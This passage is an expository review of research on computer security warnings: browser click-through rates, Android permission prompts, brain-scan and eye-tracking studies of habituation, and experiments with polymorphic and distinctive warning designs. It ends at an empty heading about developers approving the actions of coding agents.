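By this time many researchers doubted that warnings protected anyone. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues wrote in *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings* that warnings do not seem to stop people from behaving unsafely, whatever their expertise. Experts understood the warnings but dismissed them as unimportant. Laboratory results from Sunshine and colleagues also supported these doubts.

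Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, checked this belief against what people did on their own computers. They used anonymous data that Chrome and Firefox collected from consenting users, covering more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. For each type of warning, they calculated the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users bypassed to reach the site, so a higher rate means lower adherence.

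| Warning | Firefox click-through | Chrome click-through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded the malware and phishing warnings at least three times out of four. Only Chrome's certificate warning did as badly as the laboratory studies had predicted. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work, and that designers should not assume that users will ignore them.

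Sophos' *Google redesigns security warnings after 70% of Chrome users ignore them* presents the worst of these figures as a share of users, but it is a share of warnings, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose that 95 users each see one certificate warning in a month and 20% of them click through. Five others use a company server with a certificate the company made itself. They each see the warning 40 times and always click through. Together, the 100 users click through 219 of 295 warnings, or 74%, even though 76 of them heeded every warning they saw.

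If the browser remembers the exception for the company server, the five employees see one warning each, and the click-through rate is 24 out of 100, even though the same people make the same decisions. These numbers are invented, but Firefox and Chrome did differ in this way. Firefox users had to click "I Understand the Risks", then a second button, then a final pop-up that offered to remember the decision permanently. Chrome at the time could not remember exceptions. The gap between 33% and 70% therefore partly reflects how often each browser repeated its warning and partly reflects Firefox's extra steps, neither of which measures how carefully people read.

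The data also had some signs of habituation. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about an unrecognized certificate issuer, the most common certificate error, compared with 57% of warnings about an expired certificate. More frequent exposure could explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that company servers and home routers often have certificates from unrecognized issuers, and their users have good reason to continue. Click counts cannot separate the two explanations because they do not include which sites were dangerous.

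### A better result without better understanding

Google responded by redesigning the certificate warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) wanted people both to understand the warning and to heed it. (SSL is the older name for the encryption that protects web connections.) They simplified the text, removed technical terms and tested versions with short surveys. They also used what they called opinionated design, in which the layout favors the safe choice. A bright button led back to safety, while the link to proceed was plain and appeared only after the user opened an "Advanced" section.

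The new warning's designers said they had failed at their first aim, because people still did not understand the warning well. But in the field experiment nearly 30% more of all users stayed away from the site, and Chrome adopted the design. Since adherence can rise that much while comprehension barely moves, high adherence is not evidence that people read the warning. A user who glances at the page and presses the most prominent button is safe with this design, unlike with many older ones.

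According to Sophos, Google also reasoned that badly configured servers and firewalls trigger warnings when there is no attack, and that each of these false alarms teaches people to click through. A real interception could lead to imprisonment or physical harm for some users. The browser often cannot distinguish the two, so better wording alone cannot remove the false alarms.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users just after a real warning to find out why people still proceeded past browser warnings. The reasons varied with the situation, and trust in the particular site was a common one. Unlike much of the earlier research, they did not find that any single failure, such as habituation, was dominant.

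These survey answers are good evidence about the reasons people can give, but weaker evidence against habituation, because people habituate without noticing it. The people who agreed to answer a survey in the middle of another task may also have been more patient than those who declined. Even so, the finding fits the rest of the browser evidence. Most people see few full-page warnings, so habituation is unlikely to become the main problem.

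### Android permissions

Early versions of Android listed the permissions an app requested, such as access to contacts or location, each time someone installed one. The user had to accept the whole list or abandon the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and only 3% of the people surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

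The list had almost every feature that encourages people to stop reading. It appeared with each app, nearly always before a harmless installation, and after the user had already decided to install. Refusing one item meant losing the app, as with the license agreements that Böhme and Köpsell's consent dialog resembled. Repetition does not explain all of the inattention, though, since most users did not understand the list and so had no reason to look at it again.

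In 2015, Android 6.0 moved requests for the more sensitive permissions from installation to the time of use. An app now had to ask for the camera when it first needed it, which gave people context for the decision, and they could refuse and still keep the app. The system granted low-risk permissions without asking. Several short prompts replaced one long list, so the change did not necessarily reduce how often people had to decide.

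### How both sets of results can hold

One difference is that the laboratory participants saw warnings more often than the browser users did. After twenty dialogs in quick succession, 21% of Bravo-Lillo's participants noticed the change. A browser user who sees a malware page twice a year has time to recover between warnings and is closer to a participant seeing the dialog for the first time.

*The Fog of Warnings* describes an online experiment in which people habituated to a frequent notification unrelated to security and then saw a security warning once. They paid less attention to the warning and heeded it less often. The effect depended on how similar the two looked, and the experiment ruled out fatigue as the cause. A rare warning that looks like an everyday dialog can therefore be less effective even the first time it appears. Browsers avoid much of this problem by showing their warnings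 on a full page that looks unlike anything else on the screen.

False alarms help explain why people clicked through some warnings more often than others in the same browser. Chrome showed both malware and certificate warnings as full pages, yet people clicked through the certificate warnings three times as often. Malware warnings came from a list of sites that Google had found to be dangerous, while certificate errors often appeared without any attack. *Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) traced more than half of Chrome's certificate errors to problems on the user's device or network rather than to badly configured servers. People therefore had more chances to conclude that certificate warnings were false, and also more chances to habituate to them, than they had with malware warnings. The field data do not show how much each contributed.

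Defaults are probably the most neglected part of the explanation. In the repetition experiments, people who stopped reading kept pressing "Yes", which counted as a failure. On Chrome's redesigned page, people who stop reading and press the obvious button go back to safety, which counts as a success, though they may be just as inattentive. So Akhawe and Felt, who measured protection, were right that warnings can protect people, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who measured attention, were right that repetition wears it down. The dispute arose partly from this difference in what they measured.

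The safe default can keep people away from legitimate sites. Someone who turns back from such a site because its certificate has expired is counted as adhering to the warning, though they have only lost access to something they needed. This is the cookie problem from the second attractor experiment on a much larger scale, and neither Akhawe and Felt's rates nor the later rise in adherence measures it.

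### What browsers and Android do now

Browser makers have since tried to show fewer warnings and to make the remaining ones harder to pass by accident. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, compared six policies for how long a browser should remember a user's decision to proceed past a certificate error. Chrome 45 adopted their preferred policy, which remembers the decision for a week. People who often visit a safe site with a homemade certificate therefore see fewer warnings, and a bad decision to proceed is not permanent. Chrome and Firefox offer no ordinary way past a certificate warning on sites that use HSTS, a standard that lets a site require encrypted connections.

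Google's *HTTPS by Default* (2025) announced that Chrome 154, due in October 2026, would by default show a warning and ask for permission before first opening a public site that lacks an encrypted connection. The browser would not keep warning about an unencrypted site that the user visits regularly, and Google expected the median user to see fewer than one warning a week. The change became practical because most sites now encrypt their connections. Ten years earlier, the same default would have produced a very large number of warnings.

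Android still asks for permissions at the time of use, but it has added limits on repeated requests. Since Android 11, released in 2020, a user can grant access to the camera, microphone or location for one occasion only. If the user refuses a permission twice, the system stops showing that app's request. It also withdraws sensitive permissions from apps unused for several months. The one-time option, however, leads to more prompts because the app must ask again the next time, so a cautious user who always chooses it will see the most prompts.

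## What brain scans and eye tracking showed, 2014 to 2020

Click counts show what people did with a warning, but not whether they took it in. From 2014, a group based mainly at Brigham Young University in Utah tried to measure that more directly by showing people pictures of warnings and recording their brain activity, eye movements and mouse movements. The group's studies share most of their authors, so they are not independent checks on one another.

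### How a scanner and an eye tracker measure habituation

Functional MRI measures nerve cell activity indirectly by tracking oxygen in the blood, which changes in a part of the brain shortly after the cells there become more active. The scanner divides the brain into cubes, or voxels, about 3 mm on each side, and in these studies it took a new reading every two seconds. The response to a single picture is small and noisy, so researchers group all the first showings of a warning, all the second showings and so on, and estimate how strongly each voxel responded to each group. If the estimate is lower for second showings than for first showings, the voxel shows repetition suppression.

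A brain scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, and some will show such a fall by chance. Researchers therefore count a fall as a result only when enough neighboring voxels show it together.

The eye trackers in this research were cameras that recorded the position of the eye 1,000 times a second. People look at a picture in quick jumps separated by short rests, called fixations. Software identifies the jumps by their size, speed and acceleration, then counts the rests between them, leaving out blinks. Vance and colleagues cite earlier findings that people make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, even when they do not consciously recognize it. Researchers can therefore use fixation counts to detect habituation that the person could not report.

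Both measures would also fall if participants grew tired of lying in a scanner. The researchers used the standard test for fatigue, mixing in pictures of ordinary software that each appeared only once, because tiredness would weaken the response to those pictures too.

### The drop at the second showing

*Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2014) found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply as people saw the same warnings again. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reported a dramatic drop at the second showing, followed by further decreases. The general literature on habituation would predict this early, steep decline.

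They also tested a polymorphic warning, whose appearance varies. Its 12 variations were based on earlier research on warnings, and four of them held attention better than the rest in the scanner. One added a symbol, such as an exclamation point, one turned the background red, one made the warning jiggle as it appeared, and one made it zoom in to a larger size. The journal version, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), reports that 25 people were scanned and that brain regions related to attention habituated less to the polymorphic warning than to conventional ones.

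Choosing the best four of twelve designs from 25 people's scans favors designs that did well partly by luck, so a further test was important. In a second experiment, 80 participants saw either the four chosen variations or conventional warnings on their own computers, while software recorded their mouse movements. The researchers used these movements as a stand-in for attention and again found less habituation to the polymorphic warnings. Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) reported a similar eye-tracking result in *Your Memory is Working Against You*, where fixations fell more slowly for polymorphic warnings than for static ones.

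Each of these experiments lasted a single session, so they could not show whether attention came back overnight or whether people would get used to the variations too.

### Five days in the scanner

Vance and colleagues scanned the same people at the same time of day on five consecutive days. They recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 at a large American university, but a scanner malfunction reduced the sample to 15.

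For each participant, the researchers randomly divided 40 pictures of security warnings into 20 static and 20 polymorphic ones. Each static warning appeared four times a day in the same form, and each polymorphic warning appeared once a day in each of the four variations. The researchers added 20 pictures of ordinary software, each shown four times a day, and 20 more that were new each day. This made 260 pictures a day, shown in random order. Each stayed on screen for three seconds, and participants pressed a button to rate how severe its content was.

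Within a day, activity fell over the four showings in six brain regions, including visual areas in both hemispheres. The number of fixations also fell, by about a quarter of a fixation with each showing. The averages per warning declined over the week as well.

| Day | Fixations per warning | Seconds spent looking, of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.10 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 8.08 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 8.09 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 7.71 | 2.11 |
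| 5 | 7.35 | 2.08 |

Fixations fell by 19% over the week, more than half of it between the first and second days. In the conference version of the study, *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues call this a dramatic drop in attention. "Dramatic" seems too strong for the eye-tracking data, because on the fifth day participants still looked at each warning for about two of the three seconds it was displayed.

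Attention partly recovered overnight. Participants made an average of 0.37 more fixations per warning at the first showing of a day than at the last showing of the day before. Fixations fell by roughly 0.76 per warning over the four showings of a typical day, so a night without warnings restored about half of the loss.

Whether recovery shrank as the week went on is less certain. The brain scans showed significant recovery in nearly every relevant region on days two to four and none on day five, but a direct test found no significant downward trend. Vance and colleagues report a significant downward trend in the fixation counts, although their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10. Their separate analysis of looking time supports the trend more clearly.

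Fixations still declined with repeated exposure to polymorphic warnings, but more slowly than with static ones. In the researchers' model of the whole week, each showing reduced fixations by 0.115 for a static warning and 0.091 for a polymorphic one, about a fifth less. Within a single day the difference was larger, at about a third. However, people could not easily fixate on a warning while it was moving, so the researchers set the starting points equal and compared only the rates of decline. By the same model's estimates, polymorphic warnings began with about 0.7 fewer fixations than static ones and still had slightly fewer at the end of the week. The slower decline therefore does not mean that people looked at polymorphic warnings more.

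Vance and colleagues had also expected responses to polymorphic warnings to recover more overnight. They reasoned that people form a weaker memory of something that keeps changing, and that a weaker memory fades faster. Neither the scans nor the eye tracking showed greater recovery, possibly because responses to polymorphic warnings had declined less during the day and so had less room to recover.

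The brain results call for caution for two other reasons. First, by the end of the week, participants had seen each static picture 20 times but each version of a polymorphic warning only five times. Second, visual areas respond to what a picture looks like, so a changed picture should produce less suppression whether or not anyone reads its text. Some of the polymorphic advantage in the scanner may therefore be due only to the pictures being different.

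The decline from day to day may partly reflect participants getting used to the scanner. It appeared mainly in the insula, a region whose activity also rises with general arousal, and a first visit to a loud scanner is probably more arousing than a fifth. The new software pictures could have helped check this, because a participant who had become calmer should have responded less to those as well. But Vance and colleagues report tests of the daily decline only for the warnings.

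### Warnings compared with ordinary software

A warning that frightens people a little might resist habituation better than a screenshot of ordinary software. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, with 22 people in a single session. They showed 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary software six times each, and 20 other screenshots once each. Participants pressed a button to indicate whether each picture was common or uncommon in their experience.

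Warnings produced a stronger response than screenshots in parts of the frontal lobe and in the right anterior insula, which earlier research had linked to anxiety and the anticipation of harm. Kirwan and colleagues take this as a sign that people have learned to find warnings unpleasant, though they did not ask participants how the pictures made them feel. In these regions, the response to warnings still fell with repetition, much as the response to screenshots did.

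In the visual areas of the brain, screenshots produced a stronger response than warnings, which left more room for it to fall, and in some of these areas it did fall more steeply. The screenshots covered about four times the area of the warnings and had more to look at. Kirwan and colleagues adjusted for size, but could not adjust for everything else that makes a full program window more interesting than a small box.

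This result conflicts with the group's first paper, in which Anderson and colleagues found that people habituated more severely to warnings than to software. Differences between the pictures could account for either result. To settle the question, researchers would need pictures that matched in size, layout and detail and differed only in whether the text warned of a danger. In both papers, though, participants habituated to warnings and to ordinary software.

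The scans also add detail to the decline the group had reported earlier. Activity dropped at the second showing and was still falling at the sixth, and Kirwan and colleagues could not determine where it would level off. Meanwhile, activity rose in two regions of the default mode network, a set of areas that become more active when people are not concentrating on a task. The researchers suggest that participants' minds had begun to wander. This is plausible, but they inferred it from where the activity occurred, and participants still responded to 96% of the pictures.

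Tiredness does not explain most of the decline, because in nearly every region, screenshots that appeared once produced a stronger response than the sixth showing of repeated pictures. The one exception was the response to warnings in the right anterior insula. That exception may result from the design, because all the pictures that appeared only once were screenshots. Warnings produced a stronger response in the insula to begin with, so even after a real decline, a repeated warning could match a new screenshot. Warnings that appeared only once would have been a better comparison.

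### Warnings that interrupt another task

People who are busy can also miss a warning they have never seen before. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues studied this in *More Harm Than Good?* (2016) through dual-task interference, the loss of performance when someone attempts two tasks at once. Psychologists have two main explanations. In the capacity-sharing model, both tasks draw on the same limited mental resources, so each gets less than it would alone. In the bottleneck model, some mental operations can serve only one task at a time, so the other task is delayed or done less well. Brain studies have found support for both models.

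Jenkins and colleagues studied how people respond to an interruption, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied how an interruption affects the work it interrupts. In the scanner, participants held information in working memory for a short time. They also responded to permission warnings, which required them to recall what they had learned about security. A warning could appear during the memory task, immediately after it, or on its own.

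When the warning interrupted the memory task, activity fell substantially in the medial temporal lobe, which people need to recall facts and events. The size of the drop predicted how likely participants were to disregard the warning. When the warning came immediately after the memory task, activity in this region was about the same as when participants dealt with the warning alone.

The researchers then tested the timing of a browser warning in an online experiment. According to BYU Marriott's *Why We Disregard Security Warnings*, 87% of people disregarded the warning when it appeared while they were transferring a confirmation code. They paid the most attention when it appeared after a video, while a page was loading or after they had finished interacting with a website.

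Dual-task interference is therefore a seventh cause of careless clicking, besides the six described earlier. Unlike habituation, it can occur the first time a warning appears. Changing the warning's color would not obviously help, but showing the same warning a few seconds later might. Interference and habituation can also occur together, since someone who has habituated to a warning may be even less willing to interrupt a task to read it.

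Jenkins and colleagues acknowledge that this remedy is limited, and they recommend better timing only for messages that can wait, such as reminders to update software or back up files. A confirmation prompt usually cannot wait, because it holds up an action the user has just started. When the bookkeeper opens an invoice, her mail program has to show the prompt at that moment, while she is thinking about the invoice.

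### From less brain activity to worse decisions

The scans provide good evidence that the brain responds less to a repeated warning, but by themselves they do not show that people whose brains respond less will make worse decisions.

One weakness of the scanner experiments is their small samples, of between 15 and 25 participants each. Those in the five-day study and in Kirwan and colleagues' study were also young adults from a university community. Small samples are normal in this field because scanning is expensive, and repetition suppression is a large effect. From a pilot study, Vance and colleagues calculated that four participants would be enough to detect it. But that does not show that 15 were enough to measure smaller effects, such as the difference between static and polymorphic warnings. In their analysis of the brain data, Vance and colleagues also appear to treat 600 measurements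 from 15 people as almost independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

Participants in the five-day study also saw warnings much more often than people do in ordinary computer use, with 160 pictures of warnings in about 15 minutes. Vance and colleagues argue that this makes the test of polymorphic warnings stricter, because a design that slows habituation under such conditions should do even better when warnings are rare. But the advantage of a polymorphic design could be smaller in an office than in the scanner. When warnings are rare, people have time to recover between them even if the warnings are static, so there is less decline to prevent.

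Most importantly, participants in the repetition studies made no security decisions. They rated a picture's severity or said whether it looked common, and no answer could infect a computer or expose a password. They did take the task seriously, since in the five-day study they rated 99.8% of the pictures and rated warnings as more severe than ordinary software. But someone who has already rated a warning three times can give the same answer at a glance, so looking less saves effort without making the answer worse.

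Outside the scanner, too, people may pay less attention to a familiar warning and still heed it. A driver who passes the same stop sign every day barely looks at it and still stops. Vance and colleagues note that users may pay less attention to a warning because they have already decided to respond safely. This was one reason they added a field experiment that measured what people did. One of the two main explanations of repetition suppression is also consistent with this possibility. It holds that the brain responds less because it correctly predicted what it would see. The other explanation is that nerve cells have not yet recovered from the last showing. Recent evidence suggests that both contribute.

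Jenkins and colleagues found that a larger fall in brain activity predicted more disregard of warnings. But that fall was in a memory region and came from interruption, while the repetition studies mostly measured visual areas and the insula. Their result shows that reduced activity can accompany worse decisions, but does not establish whether repetition suppression does too.

The group also concluded that habituation is an automatic brain response, not willful carelessness. The scans alone cannot establish this, because deciding to stop looking would also reduce activity in visual areas. The earlier eye-tracking research provides stronger support, because people looked less at pictures they did not know they had seen before. If at least part of the decline is automatic, telling users to try harder will not be enough.

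The harm from a shorter look depends on whether the message has changed. In the scanner, the text of each warning stayed the same all week, so participants who stopped reading missed nothing new. In the experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, the text inside a familiar dialog changed, and most people missed it. The bookkeeper's warning is closer to the second case, since the box looks the same each time but the attachment is different.

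## Whether changing a warning's appearance keeps people reading

In a second experiment, Vance and colleagues had people read permission lists on their own phones, day after day, and refuse the apps that requested too much. Unlike the task in the scanner, this required people to find information in a warning's text. The experiment is the main evidence that a polymorphic design can change what people decide as well as how long they look.

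### Fifteen weekdays in an app store

The researchers recruited 134 students at an American university and built a web-based app store. They told the students that the store belonged to someone else, that the study was about how people rank apps, and that the researchers could not vouch for the apps' safety. Every weekday for three weeks, the store offered ten little-known apps from a new category, such as finance or travel. Each student had to install three on their own Android phone and rank them, for course credit and up to $40.

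Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm or changing the wallpaper. Four were forbidden: charging purchases to the student's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The researchers invented these four so that no app could have a good reason to request them, and students had to pass a quiz on the list before starting. At least one of the first three apps a student chose each day requested a forbidden permission, and each app after those had a 50% chance of doing so. Refusing these requests was always correct, so adherence in this experiment also measures the share of them that students caught.

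The analysis covers the 102 students who took part on at least seven days. Of these, 55 saw a static warning, which kept the same design throughout. The other 47 saw a polymorphic warning, whose design the store chose at random from a set of four. The store brought in a new set every four days, for 16 designs in all. Half of the designs were animated. In the ones Vance and colleagues illustrate, the box flips over, swings, pulses or stretches like a rubber band. Students saw an average of 4.74 warnings per weekday, or 71 over the three weeks, so those with the polymorphic warning saw each design only four or five times on average.

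At first, students in both groups refused 87% of the apps with forbidden permissions. By the end, those with the static warning refused 55% and those with the polymorphic warning refused 76%. The 21-point difference was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

New text in a familiar design was not enough to keep the static group reading. The list of permissions changed from app to app in both groups, so these students saw new content nearly every time. Their performance still declined, and by the end they let through almost half of the forbidden requests.

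### The decline per warning

Vance and colleagues fitted a logistic model, which works with odds instead of percentages. If a student refuses eight risky apps for every one they accept, the odds of refusing are 8. The model predicts the natural logarithm of these odds. For the static warning, leaving out the effect of a night's rest, it is

log-odds of refusing = 2.082 − 0.027 × (number of warnings seen so far).

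The odds of adherence start at e^2.082, or about 8 to 1, which corresponds to a rate of 89%. Each warning multiplies the odds by e^−0.027, or about 0.973, so they halve about every 26 warnings.

For the polymorphic warning, the log-odds fall by 0.015 less per warning, a drop of only 0.012, so the odds take about 58 warnings to halve. The polymorphic group also starts slightly higher in the model, by 0.238, but this difference could easily be due to chance, so the table omits it and starts both designs from the same point.

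| Warnings seen | Odds of refusing, static | Adherence, static | Odds of refusing, polymorphic | Adherence, polymorphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 89% | 8.0 | 89% |
| 26 | 4.0 | 80% | 5.9 | 85% |
| 52 | 2.0 | 66% | 4.3 | 81% |
| 71 | 1.2 | 54% | 3.4 | 77% |

The last row is close to what the students did. If the same line continued, adherence to the polymorphic warning would fall to 54% at about the 160th warning. The students would have needed nearly seven working weeks to see that many. The bookkeeper, who opens thirty attachments a day, would see them by early in her second week. So for someone who sees a warning this often, a polymorphic design may delay the drop in adherence by only a few days. This extrapolates well beyond the data, and since habituation usually levels off, adherence might stop falling before it reached 54%.

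The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The estimate of 0.015 has a standard error of 0.005, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.005 to 0.025, so changing the design could have removed between a fifth and nine-tenths of the decline. Students also differed a great deal. In the model, the number of warnings, the design and the rest periods together explain about 10% of the variation, and adding differences between students raises this to 35%.

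### Recovery overnight

The model includes a separate term for risky warnings that a student saw after a break of a day or more. The estimate is 0.787, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 2.2. If a student's adherence had fallen to 54%, it would go back up to about 72% on the first risky warning of the next day.

The boost of 0.787 in the log-odds applies only to the first warning of each day, so it does not cancel the decline, even though a day's worth of warnings lowers the log-odds by only about 0.13. In the model, the log-odds drop temporarily within each day and recover overnight, but they also decline more slowly from week to week. This resembles the general literature, where part of habituation fades quickly and part lasts for days or weeks.

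The evidence is weaker for recovery than for the decline. The estimate has a standard error of 0.414 and is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.03) but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.06). Vance and colleagues had predicted the direction, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from just under 1 to almost 5. Another possible explanation is that a student on the first risky app of the day still had plenty of others to choose from, whereas one who had already refused two or three might have accepted the next just to be finished.

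Recovery was no greater with the polymorphic warning than with the static one, and it did not shrink significantly over the three weeks. The scans and the eye tracking also showed no greater recovery with the polymorphic warning. A polymorphic design seems to slow the loss of attention but not to help attention recover.

### Other explanations for the students' behavior

Students who installed risky apps suffered no harm. A student who installed an app that could supposedly delete photos still had all their photos the next morning, and might reasonably have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that this crying-wolf effect could explain some of the decline, but reply that the polymorphic group had the same harmless experience and kept refusing most of the risky apps.

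I think this reply explains the gap between the groups but not the whole decline. A belief that warnings are false should not depend much on whether the box swings or flips, so the difference of 0.015 per warning probably comes from attention. The remaining 0.012 could come from the crying-wolf effect, habituation to the new designs, or boredom with an assigned task. In a final survey, students rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 and the harmless ones at 2.0. They still thought the forbidden permissions were dangerous in principle, but they may have stopped believing that these particular apps would misuse them.

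In the experiment, a student who refused only had to pick another unfamiliar app from the same page. Outside an experiment, refusing often means giving up an app one wants, and some people will read the warning and accept anyway. A new design cannot change that decision, so it could help less in ordinary use.

Vance and colleagues analyzed only the 2,695 warnings that listed a forbidden permission, so their results do not show how often students refused harmless apps. If the moving boxes simply made students nervous, the students would have refused more apps of both kinds, and adherence would have risen without closer reading. This happened with the harmless cookie in one of the attractor experiments.

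The 32 recruits who dropped out are a smaller worry. Vance and colleagues report only their total, not how many left each group. If the store had divided the 134 recruits evenly, 20 would have left the polymorphic group and 12 the static group, and the students who found the moving boxes irritating might have left first. If eight more such students had stayed and refused only 30% of the risky apps at the end, the polymorphic group's final figure would have been 69% instead of 76%, still well above the static group's 55%.

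### Warnings that look like everyday notifications

A polymorphic design helps only to the extent that habituation to one version does not generalize to the next. The 2019 paper *The Fog of Warnings*, from largely the same group, reports an experiment on this with 600 people recruited through Mechanical Turk.

Participants looked at pictures of Batman on what they believed were live websites and had ten seconds to classify each picture as a photograph or a cartoon. After each answer, a small box showed their score, and they had to click "Continue". The box imitated the one Firefox uses to ask for the user's location. Half of the participants saw a security message instead of the score after the first picture, before any score boxes, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had dismissed 14 score boxes. The website appeared to have triggered the message.

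Each person saw only one message, either one of four imitation Firefox messages or, as a check for fatigue, a picture of a yellow duck. The table converts the published odds into percentages.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through, no score boxes before | Clicked through, after 14 score boxes | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Closest | 25% | 46% | 2.60 (1.20–5.62) |
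| Install an add-on | Close | 25% | 39% | 1.95 (0.89–4.24) |
| Save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% | 1.00 (0.14–7.34) |
| Open a spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% | 0.59 (0.18–1.92) |

After 14 harmless score boxes, people were much more likely to share their location with an unknown site, even though they had not seen that request earlier in the experiment. They also responded about 1.1 seconds faster, out of roughly 4.2 seconds. Their responses to the duck did not speed up, so tiredness is an unlikely explanation.

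The result for the location request is fairly convincing. The add-on result is significant only on a one-sided test. The claim that distinctive messages are not affected is weaker still, because only about 3% of people agreed to save the program file in either condition, and the interval includes large effects in both directions. People also responded to that message about half a second faster after the score boxes. The paper treats this change as no different from zero but reports a p-value of 0.021.

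The four messages also contained different requests. An unexpected request to save a program makes little sense to someone sorting pictures of Batman, who might refuse it whatever it looked like. A cleaner test would give the same request two different appearances. Motor habit could also have contributed, since someone who has just clicked through 14 similar boxes knows where to click on the next one. The duck does not rule out this kind of learning, which the researchers mention as an alternative explanation.

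A later journal article, also called *The Fog of Warnings* and dated December 2025, reports three more experiments, two in the field and one in a scanner. Habituation again carried over from notifications to warnings, and the researchers reduced the effect by giving the warning a distinctive look or having people respond to it in a different way. They also argue that, because this generalization is unconscious, it may occur even when people can tell a warning from a notification. If so, training people to recognize warnings would not fully solve the problem.

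These experiments suggest reserving one distinctive look for warnings, which is simpler than a polymorphic design. This conflicts with the usual advice to make all the dialogs in a system look alike. A distinctive look should help most the first few times someone sees a warning, whereas changing the design should help most after many showings. An experiment comparing a distinctive static warning with a polymorphic one over several weeks would be useful, because the static version is much easier for a software company to maintain.

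### Changing the look, the content or the response

Ebert and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, classify polymorphic warnings as a form of dishabituation. Strictly, dishabituation means that people respond to the old stimulus again, whereas a polymorphic warning replaces that stimulus. This matters for design because one odd-looking warning would not necessarily make people read the next ordinary one.

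*APOLLO* (2024), a paper on a GPT-based tool that explains to users why an email may be phishing, defines polymorphic warnings as those that change their look, their content or both. It mentions two recent studies that combined a changing warning with an explanation of the particular threat. If such a warning does well, the reason may be the explanation rather than the changes. Someone who learns that a link leads to a different address from the one displayed has a better reason to stop, even the first time they see the warning.

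The app store experiment better separates the effects of appearance and content, because the content changed in both groups but the appearance changed in only one. Content may still matter, since the lists drew on a small stock of short phrases, most of which would have been familiar after a week. A sentence about the sender of this morning's invoice would give the bookkeeper more new information, if she looked at the box long enough to notice it.

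Changing the required response differs from changing a warning's appearance because it also interferes with motor habit. Shuffled options and swiping both work partly this way. *SoK* (2022), a review of research on why people fall for phishing, describes another example, in which Petelka and colleagues made users wait a few seconds before they could click a link in an email. The delay made people less susceptible to phishing, but it also slowed them down on every safe link.

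In the app store, students gave the same response to every design. However, half of the designs were animated, and a box is hard to read or dismiss while it is still flipping over. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from a short delay. Vance and colleagues do not report separate results for the animated and still designs, so it is unclear whether new colors and layouts would have worked without animation.

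### Few independent tests

Nobody outside the Brigham Young group seems to have repeated the app store experiment. The rerun by Busse and colleagues tested swiping, not a changing appearance.

Replications are rare in this field. For *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy*, Mack, Berens and colleagues (2026) searched ten years of papers from 13 conferences and workshops and found only 24 replications. None repeated the original study exactly, and about two-thirds changed more than one aspect of it. When such a replication gets a different result, it is hard to know whether the original finding was wrong or the changes caused the difference.

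*APOLLO* reports that, as far as its authors knew in 2024, no browser or email program used polymorphic phishing warnings. There is therefore no large-scale field data on them like the data Akhawe and Felt collected for ordinary browser warnings. *SoK* expects polymorphic warnings to lose their effect eventually, which is consistent with the slower decline in the app store. Nobody seems to have followed users long enough to find out when that happens or whether old designs work again after several months out of use.

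### Annoyance, recognition and forgery

The app store experiment ran for three weeks partly to find out whether people would come to dislike a warning that kept changing. The students' adherence stayed fairly high, but this does not mean they liked the warning. They were also earning credit and money, unlike people who install a game for themselves.

Annoyance can affect safety as well as comfort. Indiana University's *Fear as a complex emotion* (2025) summarizes a study of mobile security notifications in which people felt fear and irritation at the same time. Those who were more afraid than irritated tended to follow the advice, while those who were more irritated tended to reject it. The study did not test changing designs, but if animation makes people look at a warning and also irritates them, the irritation could offset some of the benefit, especially for someone who sees thirty animated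 warnings a day.

A changing warning may also be harder to recognize. Every student in the polymorphic group reported noticing the changes, and they caused no obvious confusion within one small app store. On an ordinary computer, where dozens of programs show messages, people may need a stable look to know which program a message comes from and how serious it is. Random changes also prevent designers from using the same visual features to mark dangerous cases. In the app store, a warning's look was unrelated to whether its list contained a forbidden permission. If a red background appears at random, users learn that red doesn't indicate danger.

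The same variety could help someone forge a warning. If the real one has 16 designs, a user is less likely to suspect a fake seventeenth. I give this objection less weight because a fixed look doesn't protect people very well either. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed this with an imitation Windows dialog.

The danger of a forged prompt also depends on what responding to it does. Clicking "Allow" on a forged camera prompt in a web page does not by itself give the page access to the camera, because the browser still controls that permission. But a forged prompt that collects a password or starts a download can do harm. For prompts of that kind, it is safer to keep a part of the display that other software cannot copy, as Vista did with its protected screen, and to vary only what appears inside it.

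## Developers approving the actions of coding agents

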